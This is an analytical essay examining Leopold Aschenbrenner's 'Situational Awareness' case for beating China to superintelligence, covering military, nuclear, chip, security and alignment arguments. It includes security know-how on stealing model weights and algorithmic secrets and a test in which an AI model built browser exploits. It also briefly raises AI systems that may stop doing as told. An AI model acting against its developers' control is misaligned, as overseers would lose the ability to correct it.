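# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and its case for beating China to superintelligence

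## The essays and their claim that a lead would decide a war

*Situational Awareness* is a series of essays on artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. In 165 pages, he argues that AI far more capable than people may exist by about 2030, that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else, and that the United States must therefore stay ahead of China. Policymakers, national security officials, founders and investors circulated the essays, according to Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, a *Fortune* profile.

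The German-born Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at 19 and worked for a charity that collapsed along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than their makers. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He says the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really dismissed him over a memo in which he called its defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

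Alongside the essays he launched an investment fund, also named Situational Awareness, which bets on companies likely to gain from the growth of AI. It managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. In July 2026 lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold a large part of its shares to the investment firm Citadel. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports that the fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. Critics see a conflict of interest. Several people from his old circles told Goldman that they disapprove of his raising money on a race that his writing helps to stoke. Sholto Douglas, a friend at the AI company Anthropic, answers that Aschenbrenner is backing his convictions with his own money. His financial interest is a good reason to check the argument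 closely, but it does not make the argument wrong. The fund's returns are also weak evidence either way, since AI shares can boom or crash whether or not a lead in AI would win a war.

### The argument in seven premises

Aschenbrenner wrote each essay to stand on its own. Together they make one argument:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of a skilled person at a computer, is plausible by 2027. Aschenbrenner's test is whether it can do an AI researcher's job. He extends two trends, in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, each worth about half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the two together give roughly a tenfold gain every year, before he counts the step from chatbots to agents.
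2. Hundreds of millions of such systems could then do AI research themselves and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This "intelligence explosion" would end in superintelligence: AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.
3. Whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat a rival at little cost, even a rival with nuclear weapons.
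4. China can compete. It can build power plants and data centres faster, and it can steal either the model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) or the algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that yield a better model from the same computing power).
5. If the Chinese Communist Party wins, its tyranny could last indefinitely.
6. Only a "healthy lead" of about two years would give the United States and its allies time for alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend.
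7. The US government will therefore take charge of the work, in an effort that Aschenbrenner calls The Project and expects by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner's case for beating China to superintelligence depends mostly on the claim that a lead would decide a war. In the essay on China in Situational Awareness, he grants that the United States could fall behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth and make up for it elsewhere. If superintelligence were like those technologies, losing the race to it would be a setback, and avoiding that setback would be a poor reason to run large risks.

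Before Aschenbrenner, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a technology sufficient to achieve "complete world domination", according to an article for the Lowy Institute. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the phrase caught on in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, together with the belief that AGI would come soon and suddenly. Aschenbrenner means the ability to destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties", which is more specific than Bostrom's version and so easier to test.

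### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three or five times the defender's numbers, but he writes that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis. Yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and says the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes this to a 20-to-30-year lead in technology such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

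The comparison with superintelligence depends on the speed of research. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, each year would bring at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would equal the technological gap between the coalition and Iraq. He therefore claims that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He adds that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is quick.

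The arithmetic works if one accepts the rate. The argument also depends on technology having decided the 1991 war, which the defence analyst Stephen Biddle disputes. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) argues that the coalition's tiny losses came from advanced weapons meeting a badly handled defence, and that neither would have produced them alone. US Marines fought mostly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights and lost fewer tanks than the Army did in its modern ones. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the same modern tanks almost always lost to a skilled resident team with simulated T-72s, a Soviet-designed tank that Iraq also fielded.

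Biddle's most telling evidence is a simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, a US cavalry regiment advancing through a sandstorm ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, and destroyed it. Researchers later reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle so that they could rerun it under different conditions. Biddle concentrates on two Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqis piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in below ground, as Western crews would have, and their outposts gave no warning of the attack.

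| Conditions in the simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle: both Iraqi mistakes, full US technology | 2 |
| Both mistakes corrected | almost 50 |
| Only the tank positions corrected | 5 |
| Only the warning corrected | about 2 |
| Both mistakes, but US forces without thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Both mistakes, full US technology, but a strung-out US formation | more than 25 |

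In the second row the Americans keep every technological advantage and lose over 70 percent of their vehicles. The same number of years of technological lead can therefore result in a rout or a bloodbath. Biddle's account of the wider war also differs from Aschenbrenner's. Biddle reports that 240 coalition troops died, that the coalition outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre overall, and that six weeks of bombing preceded the 100-hour ground war.

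Other analysts contested this reading at the time. Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough by itself. Biddle (1997) replied in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that Press had explained why the victory was one-sided, which is common, but not why the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of what even Israel suffered in its 1967 triumph. Biddle's question is the relevant one for Aschenbrenner, who promises the leader a victory without significant casualties.

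Biddle's work also partly supports Aschenbrenner. Correcting only one of the two mistakes barely helped the simulated Iraqis. The better the attacker's weapons, the closer to perfect the defence has to be, and few armies are close to perfect. Superintelligence might open a far wider gap than the one in 1991, and if it could also plan and direct operations, it might supply the skill along with the weapons. So the military premise may hold even without the Gulf War, its best example. But that war can't show how lopsided a victory a given number of years' lead would produce, and Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

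### Whether a lead could disable a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after an attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably take that ability away. Better sensors and analysis would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces behind enemy lines. Robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As an example of missile defense, he cites Israel and its allies, who stopped nearly all of some 300 missiles from Iran in 2024. These predictions don't assume any wholly new science, such as a way to switch off warheads remotely.

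Research on nuclear strategy supports part of this argument. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that ubiquitous sensors combined with large-scale data analysis may expose mobile missiles and submarines to detection and targeting.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, addressed the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it weapon by weapon in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation. They expect nuclear deterrence to hold unless AI advances very fast. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but the defender can jam those sensors or play recordings of a submarine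 through an underwater loudspeaker. An attacker must also find every submarine at once, because one survivor may carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile missile launchers are easier to find with image analysis, but the defender can cheaply put netting over roads, deploy dummy vehicles or drive the launchers faster.

Missile defence has the weakest prospects in their account. An interceptor system has under 30 minutes to pick out and hit warheads flying at about 20 times the speed of sound, among decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American shield that might stop North Korea's arsenal but certainly not Russia's. Israel's experience is a weak guide because protecting parts of a small country from weapons fired within the region is far easier than protecting a continent from a full intercontinental attack.

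In the best recent case for Aschenbrenner's side, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, every dollar spent on offence forces the defender to spend ten. If AI took over the design, engineering and paperwork that make aerospace hardware expensive, interceptors might fall to $100,000 while the lagging country still paid $1 million per missile, giving the defender the cost advantage. The leading country could then afford interceptors in orbit, fleets of radar satellites to search for submarine wakes, and underwater drones to follow any submarines they found.

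Pimpale forecasts that costs will fall by one order of magnitude, but the drop from $10 million to $100,000 is two. A tenfold fall would leave interceptor and missile level at $1 million each. Even that looks demanding, judging by the accounts of the two launch companies Pimpale examines. Research and administration together make up about 50 to 70 percent of their spending, so eliminating both would cut costs two- or threefold. The remaining savings would have to come from production and components. Pimpale argues that much of this is possible. For example, a satellite's star tracker may sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. The argument is reasonable but relies on a handful of products. Pimpale also expects these savings by the mid-2030s, a slower schedule than Aschenbrenner's, and concedes that a threatened country could keep up in the short term by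 building more silos, submarines and launchers.

Much therefore depends on speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast progress in AI becomes a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes first, a dangerous period follows, and Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". That is a large concession, because Aschenbrenner predicts one. Some targets would also be easier to hit in a surprise attack, because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer treatment of the same subject.

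But a short window favours only some of the methods on Aschenbrenner's list. A rival can see satellites and interceptors being deployed, while software that better interprets intelligence already collected could stay secret and might be ready within months. A leader who relied on that software would risk cities on a system that nobody can test against the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president, told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, would believe it. The AI might also have been deceived. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

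Some people would see value in a partial success. US policy has long valued limiting the damage from a nuclear war, and losing two cities is plainly different from losing twenty. Many academic strategists reply that the result would still be devastating if a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through. Aschenbrenner cannot really rely on the case for limiting damage, because he promised a victory with few losses for the winner.

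Doubts of this kind have persisted as AI has improved. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson interviews Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan accepts that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, each racing for fear that the other will, but he doubts that crossing some threshold of superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. He says that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, believes a superintelligent China could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities, and that people who work on nuclear security have great trouble accepting this. Sheehan is reporting these specialists' opinion secondhand, and Winter-Levy admits that nuclear specialists do not always keep up with the frontier of AI.

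A commentary from LawAI, a research group on law and AI, argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence survives AGI. If deterrence fails, the danger is grave whoever wins, because threatened countries will take desperate risks to keep their ability to strike back. Aschenbrenner would accept much of this second point, since he expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at the start.

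### From an invention to a fielded force

Aschenbrenner responds to the charge that all this is science fiction by saying that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down, but "no godlike advances are necessary for a decisive military advantage." The coalition's edge in the 1991 Gulf War came from ordinary advances. This is a fair reply about how exotic the weapons must be, but it leaves open how soon a country could have them in quantity, whether its forces could use them, and what the rival would be doing meanwhile.

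A two-year lead would end before most of its industrial advantage had arrived. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year once robots do the labour. At 30 percent, an economy grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 in two or three years, and it takes a decade to grow about fourteenfold, which would overwhelm a rival that stood still. Arms factories might expand much faster than the rest of the economy, but he gives no estimate for that.

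Armies must then learn to use what the factories make. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states usually adopt new technology far more slowly than engineers invent it, because they must test it and rewrite doctrine, and must do so even more carefully when a mistake could start a nuclear war. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) puts a similar question to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has also warned of a Chinese lead. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing and logistics should be overlooked.

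A rival could use this interval to disperse its missiles, build decoys or try to sabotage the leading project. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger in a footnote, where he writes that countries will have a big incentive to disable enemy data centres before the other side gains "a sufficient physical advantage". He thereby admits that a country can have superintelligence for some time before it has the forces to win with.

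Aschenbrenner also suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough to decide a war on their own, through hacking that shuts down whole militaries, or through small drone swarms and engineered diseases. Hacking is the most plausible of these, and Winter-Levy regards nuclear command networks as the hardest part of the problem to assess. But several countries have planned for the loss of command. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was gone. A successful cyberattack might give an attacker time, but the attacker would still have to deal with the missiles.

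### The authoritarian premise

Aschenbrenner thinks the stakes go beyond who wins a war. A dictator with superintelligence could police the population with millions of robots, have loyal AIs assess every citizen for dissent and use near-perfect lie detection to root out disloyalty. Above all, a single leader could control a robotic army and police force built to obey perfectly, with "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". Past dictatorships ended because people turned on them, so this one might never end. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and a free society can discover and correct its errors. His case does not rest on Western values being superior. He also says he does not know the Communist Party's intentions, but his fear comes from its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong.

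The mechanism is persuasive, and it has little to do with China. Any ruler depends on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. If machines that cannot refuse replaced them, an elected president would have the same freedom of action as a general secretary. Aschenbrenner comes close to saying so when he writes that anyone who held such power would struggle to resist "the terrible temptation" to use it. He hopes Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" to counter that temptation. Courts and elections are a real difference between the two countries at the outset, but they bind a government partly because the people who carry out its orders can refuse unlawful ones. Obedient robots would remove that check in both countries. The objection is stronger because Aschenbrenner expects the US government to run the project itself.

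China would need a lead to conquer other countries, so that danger depends on the military premise, but it would not need one to tyrannize its own people. A Chinese government that reached superintelligence two years after the United States could still build its robotic police, unless the United States stopped it. Yet once America had clearly won, Aschenbrenner would offer China a settlement including a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs". An American victory on those terms might protect other countries from the Communist Party but leave more than a billion people under the permanent dictatorship he describes.

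## Whether China can catch up, and how secure the AI companies are

Aschenbrenner's warning matters only if China can stay in the race. In June 2024 he judged Chinese models at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies, and he expected Western researchers to remain well ahead by default. But the China essay in Situational Awareness describes a clear path for China, which is to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Outbuilding the US would require chips and electricity, while stealing the algorithms would depend on weak security at American companies.

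### Chips and electricity

US export controls keep China from buying the machines that print the densest chips. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. By 2024, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could nevertheless make 7-nanometre chips, which Aschenbrenner thinks are good enough for AI. By his figures, Huawei's Ascend 910B costs about $17,000, while Nvidia's H100 costs $20,000 to $25,000 and performs about three times better, so China pays two to three times as much for the same computing power.

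He then argues that more expensive manufacturing would hardly raise the cost of a data centre. Nvidia's profit margin is so large that production costs (manufacturing, memory and packaging) make up less than 20 percent of a chip's price. Chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. Using 20 percent and 60 percent, if production costs triple and everything else stays the same, the production costs of a $100 chip rise from $20 to $60, and its price rises 40 percent to $140. A data centre that spent $60 on chips and $40 on everything else would then spend $84 on chips, raising its total cost by 24 percent.

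Aschenbrenner adds that China could probably tolerate even a tenfold increase. That is plausible if only the processor becomes ten times more expensive to make, since making it accounts for under 5 percent of the price. The data centre would then cost 27 percent more. If memory and packaging costs also rose tenfold, the data centre would cost twice as much.

This arithmetic leaves out how many chips China can make, which Aschenbrenner calls "a critical open question". He thinks there is a reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years. Quantity has turned out to be China's main problem. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's best chip also has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Altogether, Nvidia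 would produce roughly 25 times as much computing power. Huawei plans to make bigger chips, wire thousands of them together and, from 2030, stack circuits on top of each other. But Nvidia may be stacking its own, denser circuits by 2028, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

Aschenbrenner expected the largest training clusters to be limited less by chips than by industrial mobilisation, above all by the 100 gigawatts of power that a trillion-dollar cluster would need. In a decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire United States has. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026) still presents the country's electricity boom as a way to narrow the gap.

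So far, China has had more power than AI chips to use it. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia. They used the visible cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Local governments in China built data centres with little regard for demand, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the latest Five-Year Plan, and the plan reasserts central control over where they go. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since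 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, estimates that China can remotely use foreign capacity equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's total output for 2026 would equal about 750,000 H100s if every chip matched its flagship. Renting therefore provides a large part of China's supply, and the United States has begun to restrict it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects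 the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

### What algorithmic secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner thinks China would gain more from stealing American AI secrets than from building computing clusters. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power, and he estimates that they improve efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. These gains multiply, so if American companies kept their methods secret for two years, a Chinese rival would need a cluster 10 times larger to match them, and after four years it would need one 100 times larger. One year of leaked secrets would cancel the effect of the export controls, which, according to the security essay in Situational Awareness, raise Chinese computing costs by perhaps threefold.

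His annual rate has held up and may be too low. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, cites evidence that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is also close to threefold a year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate about sixfold. At that rate, two years of secrets would be worth 36 times the computing power, and four years about 1,300 times. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do.

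The comparison with export controls is weaker. Aschenbrenner estimates a threefold difference in cost, but Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take nearly three years of progress to make up for that gap. Some of the shortfall would exist without export controls, and China can reduce it by renting computing power, but the controls evidently do more than his figure implies. Kaplan, too, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a country that steals this year's algorithms still needs chips to discover next year's, and the stolen ones go out of date sooner when progress is faster.

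A common objection to Aschenbrenner is that much of the skill in training a large model is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it by practice and cannot write it down for a spy to copy. He replies that running a huge training job does take tacit skill, but Chinese companies already train large models and have that skill. The recipe, he says, such as a model's architecture or the right balance between its size and its data, "could be conveyed in a one-hour call". This is a good answer, and the RAND study supports it, since some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to leak in an overheard conversation. A stolen recipe is useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add, and China has the engineers.

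### Two thefts and five levels of security

Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of model weights just before an intelligence explosion. A stolen copy of GPT-4, he wrote, would not do much for China, but a stolen copy of an AI system that can do AI research would let China start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been years behind. Algorithmic secrets need protection earlier, because companies were already developing the methods for AGI in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while an algorithmic insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

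The security Aschenbrenner demands resembles that of a nuclear weapons programme. Data centres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, undergo strict vetting and accept limits on their freedom to leave. Running any code would require approval from several people, and the National Security Agency would keep testing the defences. He thinks companies could stop ordinary economic espionage on their own, but that only a government effort could withstand China's most capable spying.

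RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* turned such demands into five levels of security, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, with advice from 20 specialists, apply the same levels to insights.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of measures for protecting insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key computers |
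| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
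| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and the support of a top cyber power | Vetted staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Insights are harder to protect than weights at every level above the most basic. A company can keep a large file of weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas are also in documents, chat messages and employees' heads. The specialists worried most about human sources, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties. They rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords and former employees.

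In 2024 Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI company, placed itself at the lowest level of its own scale. By May 2025 the companies' security was somewhat better. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and some well below. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group that wants to make level 5 possible, called the figures a personal estimate. If the estimate is about right, a company could stop many criminals but would probably lose its weights to a top-priority Chinese operation, as Aschenbrenner feared.

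AI is also making attacks cheaper, which may weaken the protection that the lower security levels offer. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, the same budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker. The model found the flaws by analyzing fixes that had not yet reached users.

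Aschenbrenner says strict security is worth the slowdown, because American research at 90 percent speed, kept secret, beats research at full speed that China copies at once. But the 10 percent loss is an illustration, and the true loss could be far higher. Thiergart expects that dividing information into compartments, as secret government programmes typically do, would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively, and considers US security clearances too slow for an industry with so many foreign staff. RAND's specialists mostly agreed that strong measures are effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether a given secret justifies them. The answer depends partly on how long the secret would last if nobody stole it.

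### Theft, imitation and the measured gap

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party "in the next 12-24 months", or by June 2026. No such theft appears to have come to light, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because spies try to conceal their thefts. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a Google employee who copied AI code into a notes application, saved it as PDF files and uploaded them without immediate detection. He says the man was caught because of other careless acts, such as starting prominent companies in China.

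The best test of the forecast is the development of models that reason step by step, a breakthrough that did reach China. Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, as a likely part of the next advance. In January 2025, seven months after his essays, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained in this way, and published a paper on the method. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 arrived 130 days after a closed model had reached the same score. DeepSeek need not have stolen the idea, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. Aschenbrenner was right that the advance would spread quickly, but wrong to expect that better security could have kept it from reaching China. He had also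 predicted that open models would fall well behind once the leading companies stopped publishing.

Chinese companies have also found methods of their own. DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this at least partly to new algorithms. DeepSeek's well-known cost figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier research.

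Distillation is a more contentious route, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the practice is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

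Moonshot credits its progress to original designs. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, cites the company's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as evidence, because it improved on its predecessor after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. This counts against the idea that Chinese progress is all copying, but how much copying helped remains unclear, since Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier. The bunkers that Aschenbrenner proposes would not stop distillation, because customers who buy access to a model also get its answers. Screening customers and spotting suspicious patterns of questions would do more to prevent it.

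Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. Raschka calculates from a combined index of benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. In hacking, which matters more to Aschenbrenner's military argument, the best open-weight model is further behind, by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

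The true American lead is probably longer than three or four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, where developers cannot train on the questions. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and the restrictions on chips and distillation are too new to affect these figures. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind. A nine-month lead would still be well short of the two years Aschenbrenner wants.

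Even if the two countries had similar models, the one with more chips would have an advantage in an intelligence explosion, because it could run more AI systems to do the research. By the figures in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. This lead matters most if automated research drives progress, as Aschenbrenner assumes, and it gives him a stronger reason to support export controls than his threefold estimate did.

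### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

Aschenbrenner expects an extraordinary Chinese effort "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and wants the United States to plan for it. Analysts of China disagree about whether that effort has begun. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping treats AI as something that can improve many industries, from manufacturing to scientific research, which is why the government's main AI policy is called "AI+". He says Americans interpret each new result as a sign of how close AGI is, while China's leaders have not started from the conclusion that it is close. Xi did call for a nationwide mobilisation in April 2025, but the aim was "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*.

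Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for China to "explore pathways" toward AGI and treats it as separate from general-purpose language models, but the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Many Chinese scientists also expect a different route to AGI. They think a machine needs to perceive the physical world, predict what its actions will do, act through a robot body and learn from the results. This would take much longer than having software rewrite itself in a data centre. Qian notes that this theory suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, just as the American theory suits a country with plenty of chips.

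Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies are more committed than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, he told Thompson, and other companies discuss self-improving AI on calls with investors. They see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors he wants to build AGI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese developers generally take AGI to mean AI that is "smart enough to do human work", which is close to Aschenbrenner's meaning. It also describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned.

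Sheehan and Chorzempa may both be right, since one is describing the political leadership and the other the companies. Public statements are a poor guide to either. Qian points out that MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai said its new system, which trains on its own experience, had discovered more than 100 new network designs in two days. The laboratory called this a "self-evolving closed loop", but neither it nor MiniMax mentioned recursive self-improvement, American companies' term for AI that builds better AI.

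If Beijing decided to race, it would still be short of chips for years, but it could step up its spying much sooner. RAND's highest level of security requires buildings and vetted staff that can take years to prepare, so American companies have reason to improve their security now, even if Sheehan is right about China's present aims.

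## Whether winning the race would make superintelligence safer

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough to win a war, but he asks for two years because of safety. In the China essay, he expects that partway through the intelligence explosion, the leading project will no longer be sure that its AI systems will do as they are told. It may then have to "cash in" part of its lead by stopping for, say, six months, or by moving a large share of its computing power from building better AI to alignment. A project two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month pause, but one only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so he thinks it would almost certainly not pause.

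A healthy lead therefore improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time it provides. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described some of the difficulties in a review of the essays. Nobody knows in advance which new model will be the dangerous one, so the leader may stop too early or too late, and a pause probably works only once. The leader also will not dare to pause unless it is confident of its margin. And the extra time changes the outcome only if alignment is hard enough to need it but not so hard that a year or two makes no difference. Even so, Mowshowitz's rough guesses support Aschenbrenner's view that time is valuable. He gives about a 40 percent chance of solving alignment with several years and good conditions, and perhaps 10 percent with very little time.

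The measured American lead in 2026 is about three to ten months, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. Ordinary precautions would use up much less. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If that is right, companies can test and monitor their systems carefully with the lead they have, and only a long halt requires Aschenbrenner's two-year lead.

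### Why he calls a treaty fanciful

Aschenbrenner considers it "fanciful" to hope that both countries will agree to stop, even though neither would then need a lead. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it will also see that military dominance is at stake. It will be tempted to break the agreement with a secret or sudden dash for superintelligence, known as breakout, and will fear that the other side is planning the same.

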